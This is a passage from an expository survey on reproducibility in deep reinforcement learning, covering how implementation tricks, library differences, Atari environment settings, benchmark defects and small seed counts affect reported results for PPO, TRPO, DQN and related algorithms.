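A share above 100% means PPO's way of updating the policy lowered the score on average, and the tricks more than made up for it. The smallest share in any order is 52%, on Walker2d, so the claim that the tricks produced most of PPO's lead over TRPO holds on these three tasks, though "most" could mean only slightly more than half.

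The same calculation becomes unwieldy with more components. Nine tricks can be added in 362,880 orders, and even the 512 combinations were too many to train. Most ablations instead remove one component at a time from the finished system, which is equivalent to adding it last. On Humanoid, this method would put the tricks' contribution at 132 points for PPO and 444 for TRPO.

### Unequal searches

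The versions did not all receive the same amount of tuning, which makes them harder to compare fairly. According to the paper's appendix, Engstrom and colleagues took PPO's tricks and their settings from OpenAI's code, then searched over the value network's learning rate, the clipping limit and the learning-rate schedule. For TRPO+ they also searched over the tricks themselves, and they added another trick, a schedule that changes the limit on the KL divergence during training, as a counterpart to PPO's learning-rate annealing.

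The final settings on Humanoid also differ in λ, which was 0.85 in TRPO+'s advantage estimates and 0.95 in PPO's, and in gradient clipping, which TRPO+ used and PPO apparently did not. Part of TRPO+'s 224-point lead may therefore come from the wider search, and PPO might have scored higher if its tricks had also been tuned.

PPO-M and TRPO had no tricks to tune, so comparing them is the fairest test of the two update methods. PPO-M scored 56 points below TRPO on Walker2d and 99 above it on Hopper, but the confidence intervals overlapped on both tasks. On Humanoid, PPO-M scored 88 points (15%) higher, and the intervals didn't overlap, so PPO's update method may well have had a modest advantage there even without the tricks.

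### PPO without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues also switched off the clipping in PPO's objective, by setting ε to 10³², and kept the tricks. This version, PPO-NoClip, scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. All three scores are higher than PPO-M's, which suggests that PPO's performance depends less on clipping than on the tricks.

The paper says that PPO-NoClip often matches standard PPO. That is fair for Humanoid, where PPO-NoClip scored 25 points more, and roughly fair for Hopper, where it scored 142 fewer and the confidence intervals just overlap. On Walker2d it scored 425 fewer, and the intervals don't overlap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) nevertheless cites the experiment as finding that PPO without clipping "performs indistinguishably from the full algorithm".

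PPO-NoClip may have worked without clipping partly because its policy learning rate was between 5 and 7.5 times lower than standard PPO's, depending on the task. Smaller steps presumably helped limit changes to the policy, as clipping normally does. The difference in learning rate could also help explain why Schulman and colleagues got such poor scores without clipping in the original PPO paper. Removing a component without retuning the other settings measures how much those settings relied on it, whereas retuning them tests whether the component was necessary.

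*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares PPO with and without clipping on image generators, using the same training configuration for both, on tasks that test colour, shape and texture. Without clipping, training was less stable and ended with lower rewards on all three. This is evidence that clipping can matter outside robot control, but a lower learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

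### What the tricks did to the policy updates

PPO was designed to keep each new policy within a trust region, the set of policies that count as close enough to the old one. Scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it does, so Engstrom and colleagues tracked the largest probability ratio in the batch and the average KL divergence between successive policies while training on Humanoid.

In both PPO and PPO-M, the probability ratio repeatedly exceeded 1 + ε, the threshold at which clipping begins. When an action has a positive advantage, clipping removes the incentive to raise the ratio further but doesn't lower it.

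The average KL divergence for both PPO and PPO-M stayed below 0.07, the limit TRPO used on this task. In PPO-M it tended to rise throughout training, while in PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Both use the same clipped objective, so the tricks (or the settings tuned along with them) must have changed how far the policy moved. Learning-rate annealing is a plausible cause because it makes later steps smaller, though the experiment didn't isolate it.

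This finding is arguably more important than the scores, because the tricks changed the property that was supposed to explain why the algorithm works. If they had only raised scores, a researcher could subtract their effect and study the algorithm without them.

### A quarter of a million agents

In the same year, Andrychowicz and colleagues at Google looked for the choices that matter in any algorithm of this family, rather than trying to explain the gap between two algorithms. They first checked that their program, with all options set as in OpenAI's code, roughly matched the scores in the PPO paper. They then ran eight sets of experiments. In each set, they randomly varied the learning rate and one group of the 50-odd choices, such as those about network architecture.

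They ran each configuration on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid with three seeds and kept the median score. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of scores among the configurations that used it. This is about the best score a researcher could expect from trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

The results for PPO's tricks were uneven:

| Choice | Effect on the five robot tasks |
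|---|---|
| Smaller initial weights in the policy's last layer | Large benefit |
| Observation normalization | Crucial on all except Hopper |
| Normalizing the value function's targets | Crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, slightly helpful on Hopper and Ant, harmful on Walker2d |
| Tanh activations | Best of the functions tested |
| Learning-rate annealing | 15% gain on Ant, very small gains on three other tasks |
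| Gradient clipping | Small gain |
| Observation clipping | Little evidence of benefit |
| Orthogonal instead of other common initial weights | Little difference |
| Value clipping | Harmful at every limit tested |

Ordinary hyperparameters also mattered a great deal, including the learning rate, the discount factor and the amount of data collected before each round of updates.

The two studies are compatible on value clipping. Engstrom and colleagues did not list it among the tricks that PPO needed, and Andrychowicz and colleagues advise against it. Some programmers have since dropped it. For example, *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025) leaves out both value clipping and learning-rate annealing, citing later tests that found little or no benefit.

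Reward scaling improved PPO on Walker2d in the earlier experiments, but normalizing the value targets hurt it in the later ones by Andrychowicz and colleagues. They suspect that value clipping explains the difference, since they had turned it off for their normalization experiment. This is plausible because value clipping is stricter when returns are large, so reward scaling could have helped mainly by loosening this limit. Nobody has confirmed this, and the two rescaling methods also differed.

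The disagreement about annealing may come from how the studies measured performance. Engstrom and colleagues used the reward at the end of training, when a shrinking learning rate should help most. Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged performance over the whole run, so an improvement near the end counted for less. For initialization, Engstrom and colleagues switched orthogonal matrices and layer scaling on and off together. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied them separately and found that the scale of the policy's last layer was what mattered.

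Later summaries can lose these distinctions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says the Google study identified observation normalization, orthogonal initialization and learning-rate annealing as the three most influential choices. Only observation normalization fits what Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote. They found that the initialization scheme made little difference apart from the last layer, and called annealing "of secondary importance".

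The Google study also found more benefit from PPO's clipped objective. It was the best of six policy objectives on four of the five tasks and among the best on HalfCheetah. It still led on Ant and Humanoid when each objective used its own best settings. The six did not include TRPO, so these results don't contradict the finding that tricks explain most of PPO's lead over TRPO. Plain policy gradient, which makes actions with positive advantages more likely without limiting the size of the change, did worse on all five tasks.

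### An earlier case of misplaced credit

Researchers had already traced the gains of other algorithms to a different source than the one claimed. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) examined several methods meant to make learning less noisy. The "baselines" in the title are numbers that the algorithm subtracts from its estimates to reduce noise, not rival methods used for comparison.

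Suppose a CartPole agent gets a return of 75 after pushing left and 65 after pushing right from the same state. Subtracting an offset of 70 from both leaves +5 and −5. The agent still learns that left is better, but the updates are smaller and less erratic. The offset is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't change the average direction of the updates. Ordinary algorithms use the value network's prediction as the offset.

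In 2017 and 2018, several groups proposed offsets that also depend on the action. These can remove more noise in theory, but subtracting a different number for each action shifts the average update, so the algorithm has to add a correction:

update = (A − φ(s, a)) ∇log π(a|s) + ∇E[φ(s, a)]

A is the estimated advantage before the subtraction, φ is the offset, and ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of action a. The second term is the correction, which averages over the actions the policy could take.

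Tucker and colleagues split the noise into three parts, which came from the states visited, the action chosen and the events that followed. An action-dependent offset can reduce only the second. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the learned action-dependent offsets removed no more noise than ordinary ones. But the original papers had reported substantial improvements, so the researchers examined the published code.

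The program for Q-Prop divided the first term of the update by a standard deviation, a common trick, but didn't divide the correction. If the standard deviation is 10, the first term shrinks to a tenth while the correction stays the same, so the two no longer balance. Tucker and colleagues divided both terms and trained with ten seeds. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the repaired version did about as well as TRPO, while the original program outperformed both methods. Q-Prop's improvement depended on an imbalance that the paper didn't describe, even though the paper had advertised the method as free of such bias.

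The original paper on another method, based on Stein control variates, reported noise reductions of up to a millionfold. But the value network in its code was poorly trained, which left a lot of noise for any extra offset to remove. Tucker and colleagues added an offset that ignored the action, and it removed about as much noise as the original method's. In the code for a third method, LAX, a bug gave LAX a different advantage estimate from that of the method it was compared with, though the original team had recently corrected this. The code also measured the noise of an update that neither method used. After repairs, LAX showed no improvement on the robot task.

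These cases are less clear-cut than PPO's tricks, since Tucker and colleagues thought the original researchers might not have known about some of the decisions in their code. An ablation is little help here, because researchers won't think to switch off a component they don't know is there. All three groups had released their code, and Tucker and colleagues say their study, which uncovered the discrepancies, would have been impossible otherwise.

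### Is the value network the real cause?

Tucker and colleagues also found that errors in the value network added far more noise than an action-dependent offset could remove. They modified the network to account for the time left in an episode, and this change alone consistently improved TRPO.

In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) argue that PPO beats plain policy gradient mainly because it trains its value network more. With the usual settings, PPO updates both networks 320 times on each batch, while plain policy gradient updates them once. Wang and colleagues kept the single policy update and increased only the number of value updates. With 50 or more value updates per batch, plain policy gradient matched PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and beat it on Ant and Humanoid. In one comparison on Walker2d, its average score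 after five million steps was 3,458, compared with 2,528 for PPO.

Their experiments on current versions of the robot tasks also bear on two older findings. On Hopper, PPO again exceeded its ratio limit. When they cut its ten passes over each batch to one, it stayed within the limit but scored lower, so its success evidently did not come from keeping to the trust region. Reward scaling helped plain policy gradient with 1 or 10 value updates per batch but made no significant difference with 100. This supports the idea that reward scaling works mostly by making the value network easier to train. If so, extra training can replace the trick.

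However, the study did not run PPO with its best settings. It left out reward scaling, annealing and advantage normalization, although Wang and colleagues report that reward scaling has a negligible effect on PPO. Plain policy gradient also had a higher learning rate on four of the five tasks, 0.0007 against PPO's 0.0003. With larger minibatches and fewer passes, PPO did significantly better on Ant and Humanoid than the default version that plain policy gradient had beaten. The study also used only five seeds per task, while *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 100 runs per task for PPO.

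The result seems to conflict with plain policy gradient's poor performance in the Google study, probably because Andrychowicz and colleagues used the same number of passes for both networks. More passes would have trained the value network better but also changed an unrestricted policy too much. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the number of passes separately for each network. They see PPO's clipping as another solution, since it prevents excessive policy updates while the value network continues to train.

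The number of value updates can't easily explain the gap between PPO and PPO-M, because Engstrom and colleagues list ten passes over the data for the value network in every version, with or without the tricks.

### Tricks that depend on other tricks

Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, applied tricks from DreamerV3 to PPO. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and had achieved top scores on many benchmarks with a single set of hyperparameters. Its paper describes its tricks openly, and several looked general enough to improve other algorithms. Sullivan and colleagues tested these in PPO on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks, first all together and then one at a time.

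The most influential was symlog, which compresses the value network's targets with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1).

Symlog compresses large values, so a return of 10 becomes 2.4 and a return of 1,600 becomes 7.4. In Atari games with reward clipping, it made PPO slightly worse. Without clipping, it improved PPO substantially, and the full set of tricks recovered most of the performance that clipping normally provides. Reward clipping also limits large values, so PPO gains little from using both. Symlog would therefore have seemed useless or essential in an ablation, depending on whether rewards were clipped.

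Tuning also makes it harder to tell how much the tricks contribute. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) compared plain PPO with six versions that each added one kind of normalization. They tested all seven on the same 625 combinations of four hyperparameters, with over 4.3 million training runs across five robot tasks in Brax, a fast physics simulator.

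Their sensitivity measure is the average score with the best setting for each task, minus the average score with the best single setting for all tasks. Suppose setting A scores 0.9 on Hopper and 0.3 on Ant, while setting B scores 0.5 and 0.8. Choosing the better setting for each task gives an average of 0.85. The best single setting is B, with an average of 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.2.

When Adkins and colleagues tuned PPO for each task, all three ways of normalizing advantages raised its score but also made it more sensitive to its settings. For PPO's usual method, the score rose by more than the sensitivity, so a researcher who uses one setting for every task would still benefit. The two methods based on DreamerV3 raised sensitivity by more than the score, so they were worse than no normalization when all tasks shared a single setting.

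Observation normalization had a negligible effect on the tuned scores. The Google study found almost the reverse, with observation normalization crucial and advantage normalization unimportant. The two studies used different simulators, and Adkins and colleagues used Swimmer in place of Humanoid. They also tuned the policy and value network learning rates separately, each over a ten-thousandfold range, which may have let plain PPO adapt to inputs it would otherwise have handled badly.

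## Do different programs for the same algorithm give the same results?

Researchers who need PPO or TRPO for a comparison rarely write the program themselves, because several groups publish versions of each algorithm. If tricks account for much of an algorithm's score, versions with different tricks should score differently even when their hyperparameters match, yet users often treat the versions as equivalent.

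Alongside their 2017 experiments on seeds, Henderson and colleagues compared three public TRPO programs: the original code, the rllab library's version, and OpenAI's version in Baselines. They did the same for Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that learns continuous actions from a stored collection of past experience. They used each program to train five agents for two million steps, with networks of two 64-unit layers. The table gives the average return and its standard error.

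| Algorithm | Program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO | rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG | rllab++ | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG | rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

A new method that scored 1,000 on HalfCheetah would beat two of these TRPO programs but score far below the third. No single program is best on every task, because OpenAI's TRPO came last on HalfCheetah and first on Hopper. In a separate comparison over 500 rounds of training, rllab's TRPO again scored higher than OpenAI's on HalfCheetah (3,576 to 1,046) and lower on Hopper (2,021 to 2,965).

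Some of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. On HalfCheetah, rllab's TRPO led OpenAI's by only about one and a half standard errors, though the original TRPO code led OpenAI's by about six. The programs also differed in more than tricks. The rllab version predicted values with a linear function because it offered no neural network for this, and the programs used different optimizers for the value function. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of program matters, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from tricks.

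### Five PPO programs on 56 Atari games

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They first looked for papers in which researchers had treated different programs as interchangeable, and found 23. In one, the researchers compared single-agent results from one program with multi-agent results from another. Hundal and colleagues searched mainly for papers that mentioned at least two popular libraries, so the 23 papers show that this practice exists but not how common it is.

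A pilot study of DQN suggested that different programs might give different results. The researchers trained five DQN programs on three Atari games with the same hyperparameters, and most did worse than Dopamine's version, which DQN's designers had endorsed. Two differences in the code stood out. At the start of a game, before there are enough frames to fill the network's input, Stable-Baselines3 repeats the available frame, while Dopamine fills the gap with zeros. The second difference is when the programs start to reduce exploration. DQN takes a random action with probability ε and lowers ε over time. Stable-Baselines3 starts lowering it immediately, but Dopamine waits.

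For the main experiment, the researchers chose five PPO programs: OpenAI's Baselines, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They gave all five the same hyperparameters, close to those in the PPO paper, and trained each on 56 Atari games with five runs per game, or 1,400 runs in total. They converted the average reward over the last 100 training episodes into a human-normalized score:

score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

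If random play earns 10 points, a professional game tester earns 110 and the agent earns 160, the score is 1.5. Hundal and colleagues call any score above 1 superhuman.

Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL were superhuman in half of their runs. RLlib and Tianshou were superhuman in fewer than 15%.

To compare two programs overall, the researchers paired every run of one with every run of the other on each game, giving 25 pairs per game, and calculated the share of pairs that each program won. They then averaged the shares over the 56 games. On this average, the three strong programs were about equal, but separate tests for each game found significant differences among them in nine of the 56.

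The three strong programs are closer to versions of one program than to independent replications of the paper, so their similar scores are weaker evidence for PPO's reliability than independent replications would be. According to the ICLR Blog Track post on PPO's details, the developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL closely matched the official ppo2 code, including its tricks. The post's table of published scores gives about 409 points in Breakout for ppo2, 398 for Stable-Baselines3 and 402 for CleanRL.

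### How many of the nine differences are real?

Hundal and colleagues counted the programs as performing differently on a game if the p-value for that game was below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the programs were equally good. If they were equally good on all 56 games, about three games (56 × 0.05 = 2.8) would be expected to fall below the threshold by chance.

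While looking for causes, the researchers found that Baselines let episodes run longer than the other two programs did. They gave it the same limit of 108,000 frames and trained it again. The table lists the average rewards and p-values before and after this change.

| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with limit | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | < 0.0001 | 0.092 |
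| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | < 0.0001 | 0.107 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | 0.0047 | 0.0057 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | 0.0003 | 0.036 |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | 0.0092 | 0.996 |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
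| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | 0.014 | 0.0082 |

A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. With 56 tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.0009. Before the change to the episode limit, four of the nine differences remain significant at this threshold: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull. After the change, only Chopper Command remains significant.

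The correction is strict, and with five runs per program it will miss some real differences. If the programs were identical and the 56 tests independent, nine or more low p-values would turn up about 0.2% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for the original nine. Six or more would turn up about 6% of the time. Several differences are therefore still likely to be real after the fix, but it is hard to say which.

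The two columns of p-values are also not independent, because the researchers trained Baselines again but reused the runs from the other two programs. If Stable-Baselines3 had a lucky set of runs in Zaxxon, for instance, that luck would lower the p-value in both columns. Chopper Command doesn't have this problem, because two separate sets of Baselines runs averaged 841 and 914 while the other programs averaged over 5,500.

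### Tracing the differences to the code

Some differences between programs, such as the episode limit, have nothing to do with PPO. Baselines loaded its games through Gym, a library whose default limit was more than 108,000 frames (30 minutes of play at 60 frames per second). Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL used Gym's successor, Gymnasium, which ends episodes at exactly 108,000 frames. In Atlantis, a competent agent can keep scoring almost indefinitely, so the longer limit more than doubled the Baselines score. In Double Dunk and Tennis, it lowered the score, perhaps because losing agents had more time to lose points.

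Hundal and colleagues also found that Baselines clipped gradients with a different library function and could average them over several processes. They switched off each feature in turn, but the differences between the programs remained. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL then suggested two other possible causes, value clipping and the handling of time limits.

The time-limit problem is the CartPole error described earlier, in which a program treats a time limit like a fall. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes truncation (the environment cuts the episode short) from termination (the task is over). After termination, the target for the last state is the last reward, r. After truncation, it should be r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the predicted return from the next state. If the last reward is 1, the predicted return is 20 and γ is 0.99, the correct target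 after truncation is 20.8. A program that treats truncation as termination uses a target of 1 instead, so the network learns far too low a value for the last state.

For his Leiden University master's thesis, *How Stable are Baselines*, Janssens (2025) read the code of several libraries line by line. He found that Stable-Baselines3 adds the missing future value when an episode hits the time limit, but CleanRL's PPO for continuous actions doesn't, so it repeats the error in the official code.

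Value clipping also differs. CleanRL uses the official formula, which takes the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors. Stable-Baselines3 leaves value clipping off by default and, if the user turns it on, computes the error from the clipped prediction alone. Suppose again that the old prediction was 60, the target is 75 and the limit is 0.2. If the prediction falls to 59, the official formula uses the unclipped error, which pushes the prediction back up. In Stable-Baselines3, small changes to the network leave the clipped prediction at 59.8, so this example can't correct the mistake.

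Stable-Baselines3 differs from the other two programs in both suspected features. That is consistent with the results on Gopher, Krull, Robotank and Zaxxon, where Stable-Baselines3 is the outlier, but not with those on Chopper Command, where Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL have similar scores and Baselines is far behind. The Chopper Command difference is the best established of the nine and the hardest to explain. Nobody has reported changing the two features and rerunning the six games, so their effect on these scores is untested.

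The two weak programs probably performed poorly for different reasons. Tianshou's developers traced their program's results to a misleading code example in their own repository, which the researchers had followed. RLlib's developers had not acknowledged the PPO report by the time the study came out, so the cause of RLlib's poor results is unknown.

Users of RLlib have run into similar trouble. In *PPO results do not match StableBaselines3 results with same settings*, a thread on the library's forum, a user lists 13 environment settings, from the size of the image to the random actions at the start of a game. RLlib's PPO did not match the results from Stable-Baselines3 even with settings the user believed identical. In another thread, *Unable to replicate original PPO performance*, a user reports that the same hyperparameters gave the expected results in Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL,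 but not in RLlib. The programs and the five runs per game in that thread match those in the study by Hundal and colleagues, so it may describe the same project and not be independent confirmation.

Hundal and colleagues suspected critical bugs in both weak programs. The contrast between 50% and 15% is a useful warning to anyone choosing a library, but it shouldn't be used to measure what tricks contribute to PPO. The much smaller differences among the three strong programs are better evidence of that.

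### Can a different program change a study's conclusions?

Different scores would be less of a problem if every program led to the same conclusions. Hundal and colleagues checked this by repeating three HalfCheetah experiments from a 2017 study by Islam, Henderson and others, which recommended settings for DDPG and had more than 300 citations. They replaced the original study's DDPG program, which someone else had written, with the version in Stable-Baselines3, and again did five runs for each setting.

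| Setting | Original finding | Finding with Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Layers of 400 and 300 units beat both alternatives | Tied with two layers of 100 units; both beat layers of 100, 50 and 25 |
| Reward scale | Unscaled rewards beat both alternatives | No clear winner |
| Batch size | 128 beat 64 and 32 | 128 beat 64 and 32 |

Hundal and colleagues describe two of the three outcomes as flipped. That is a strong word, because the clear winner in each case ended up tied, not beaten. With five runs, a tie can easily mean that the experiment was too small to find a difference. They also compared their new runs with the published curves and did not rerun the original program, so different seeds or newer versions of the robot simulator could account for some of the change.

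Still, a reader who followed the 2017 advice and chose the larger network for Stable-Baselines3 would have used extra computation without a measurable benefit.

Janssens tested whether algorithms rank the same in different libraries. He trained PPO and two other algorithms for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC, on eight simulated robot tasks. He used three libraries (Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL), four sets of hyperparameters and five seeds, for a total of 1,440 runs of three million steps each.

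Scores for the same algorithm sometimes differed greatly between libraries, but the ranking of the three algorithms mostly stayed the same when the libraries used the same hyperparameters. Exceptions were most common on Swimmer and Walker2d. When each library used its own default settings, the ranking arguably changed in half of the comparisons. A claim like "SAC beats PPO" is therefore fairly reliable under matched settings but much less reliable under a library's defaults.

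Matching the settings is harder than it sounds. TD3 and SAC keep a slowly changing copy of a network for computing learning targets, and a number τ controls how fast it changes. In most programs the update is

copy ← τ × network + (1 − τ) × copy.

TorchRL swaps the roles that τ and 1 − τ have in CleanRL. If a user moved a τ of 0.005 from CleanRL to TorchRL, the slow-moving copy of the network would take on 99.5% of the current network at every update instead of 0.5%, so it would no longer change slowly. Janssens noticed the swap and corrected for it.

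Other settings have the same purpose but different units. PPO users set the size of a minibatch in Stable-Baselines3, but the number of minibatches in CleanRL. For TD3 and SAC, Stable-Baselines3 counts every step in every copy of the environment towards the planned length of training, while CleanRL counts one step for all the copies together. With four copies, CleanRL would collect four times as much experience from the same setting.

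Users can't remove some differences by changing a setting. When PPO chooses an action outside the permitted range, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL replace it with the nearest limit. TorchRL applies the tanh function to every action, which also changes actions that were inside the range. TorchRL's PPO doesn't appear to clip gradients either. In each of two experiments by Janssens, one of TorchRL's five runs failed because the actions were no longer valid numbers, and he suspects that the missing clipping was the cause.

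Janssens varied only the hyperparameters that all three libraries let users change. He left the rest at each library's own value, so some of the differences he attributes to code come from unmatched hyperparameters. TD3, for example, had layers of 400 and 300 units in Stable-Baselines3 but two layers of 256 in the others. He also didn't test individual differences in the code, so the ones he lists are only possible causes.

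He also tried to match the original papers' scores. With the original settings, 38.9% of his results agreed with the published ones, 31.5% were worse and 29.6% were better. The papers had used older versions of the robot tasks, which complicated the comparison.

### Environment settings that act like tricks

Software between the algorithm and an Atari game usually alters what the agent sees, what it can do and when the game ends. This software's settings aren't strictly implementation tricks, but they also make results harder to reproduce. Castro varied several of them while training DQN, with five seeds each, and found that they could greatly affect scores.

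With frame skipping, the game repeats each action for several frames, usually 4, so at 60 frames per second the agent makes 15 decisions per second. The early Atari experiments used 5, and the value changed to 4 with DQN. The software also merges the last two skipped frames by taking the brighter value of each pixel.

Frame skip changes the meaning of other numbers, such as the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks ahead by about 1/(1 − γ), or 100 decisions. That is about 6.7 seconds of play with a frame skip of 4, but only 1.7 seconds if the agent decides at every frame. Two researchers who both report a discount factor of 0.99 may therefore have trained agents that look ahead over very different lengths of time.

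Frame stacking gives the network several recent frames at once, usually four. A single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. With the standard values for skipping and stacking, the four frames span about a quarter of a second. The equations of reinforcement learning normally assume that the agent observes the complete state of the environment. Castro argues that the strong effect of both settings shows that a single frame in this benchmark isn't the complete state, because if it were, adding older frames shouldn't help.

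The action set can also vary. In any given game, many of the 18 joystick actions do the same thing as another action. In Phoenix, for example, pushing the joystick down and left does the same as pushing it left. Most libraries therefore offer a minimal set by default, which has 8 actions for Phoenix. An untrained agent that acts at random wastes fewer moves with the smaller set, so it can explore the game more easily.

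Some settings add randomness. Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can in principle succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. DQN's designers began each game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. Later researchers introduced "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The current version of the Arcade Learning Environment does this with a probability of 0.25 by default. Scores obtained with and without sticky actions therefore come from different tasks, even if the game has the same name.

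Reward clipping is on by default in Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, Gymnasium and Dopamine, so it is less likely to cause differences among them. The agent trains on clipped rewards, but researchers judge it by the unclipped score.

The option to end an episode when the agent loses a life is the setting most likely to surprise someone, because its default differs between libraries. It replaces the learning target r + γV(s′) with r at every lost life, so the value network learns to predict no further reward even though the game continues. Suppose an agent with lives to spare would score another 20 points on average after losing one. Losing that life normally makes little difference to its expected score. Turning the option on makes the loss look as bad as the end of the game, which gives the agent a much stronger reason to avoid losing lives.

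Researchers can still compare algorithms fairly if they train all of them with the same settings. The comparison may be misleading if they copy a baseline's score from another paper, or run the new method in one library and the baseline in another.

### Defects in the benchmark itself

Some features of the standard robot tasks were mistakes. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes corrections to tasks that have appeared in hundreds, perhaps thousands, of papers. One simulated robot had feet with different friction, 0.9 on the right and 1.9 on the left. Another error gave the agent a bonus for being "healthy", which roughly means upright, even when it was in an unhealthy position. Correcting this made agents learn faster. A penalty for forceful contact was also always zero.

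The simulator software could also change a task's reward. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, users of older versions of the Ant task reported that contact forces were always zero with some releases of the Python interface to the MuJoCo simulator. A user in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* pointed out that the rewards for Ant and Humanoid therefore depended on the version of MuJoCo. Two laboratories could run the same PPO code on the same named task but train their agents on slightly different rewards.

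Defects of this kind are hard to notice because training finishes normally and the scores look plausible. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) documented five such defects in their own benchmark, where an agent assigns electric vehicles to charging stations in simulated traffic in the Moroccan cities of Rabat and Tangier. They compared DQN, its variant Double DQN, a simpler learning algorithm that stores its values in a table, and two agents that don't learn.

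The largest measured error was in the count of rejected vehicles. The program checked every vehicle once per simulated second, and each time it found one without a station, it recorded a new rejection and a new penalty. In one set-up, DQN appeared to cause 9,402 rejections per episode although the simulation launched only 75 vehicles, an inflation of at least 125 times. The average inflation was roughly 100 times in Rabat and about 10 times in Tangier. The repeated counting also filled DQN's stored experience with near-copies of the same failure.

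Another defect almost removed a term from the reward. The reward was supposed to penalize agents for sending a driver on a long detour. The program had already divided the distance by a maximum to give the neural networks an input between 0 and 1, but the reward function treated this number as a distance in metres and divided it by 10,000. When a vehicle finished charging, the detour penalty could therefore reach only 0.0001 instead of 1. The table-based agent received the distance in metres, so its penalty was applied in full. The benchmark was thus comparing algorithms trained on different rewards.

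The project's documentation specified 17 inputs for the agents' networks, but the code supplied only 13, omitting the four that described the power of the charging stations. When Moumni and colleagues trained networks with each set of inputs and tested them on 499 identical situations, the two versions chose different actions about 16% of the time. The difference in inputs had no statistically significant effect on waiting times, completed charges, energy delivered or vehicles served.

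A fourth defect was in an ablation. A new reward design limited rewards to the range from −2 to 1 as a side effect, and the program kept this limit even when the researchers switched the design off. The version meant to be unmodified therefore still included part of the new design.

The remaining defect was that the agents and the simulated stations took their random numbers from the same sequence. DQN drew up to 64 numbers at each learning step and the random agent drew one, so the next number, which decided whether a station broke down, differed between the two agents. Using the same seed was supposed to give every agent the same breakdowns, but it did not.

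To test whether this last defect had changed any conclusions, the researchers trained 56 more agents, covering two traffic scenarios, two reward designs, shared or separate random numbers, and seven seeds. Sharing the random numbers changed the sequence of breakdowns in all 28 pairs of runs, but it had no significant effect on the comparison between the two reward designs. Moumni and colleagues cautiously describe this result as evidence of robustness.

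With seven seeds, their test could not have found a significant effect, however large. It depends on whether the differences for all seven seeds have the same sign, and seven signs can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Even if all seven agree, the two-sided p-value is 2/128, or about 0.016. The researchers corrected for running eight such tests, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. That would have required at least nine seeds.

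## Can a real gain be told from luck and extra tuning?

Many researchers use even fewer seeds than the seven that Moumni and colleagues used. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report that 3 to 10 runs per task are typical, largely because of the computation required. Five runs on each of 50 or so Atari games can take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. With so few runs, a useless trick can appear to work because its runs happened to go well, or because its inventors tuned it more than the baseline.

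### Ten runs of one program

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were clearly different, and a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside the groups, gave p = 0.0016. If the curves had been labeled as two different algorithms, most readers would have concluded that one was better.

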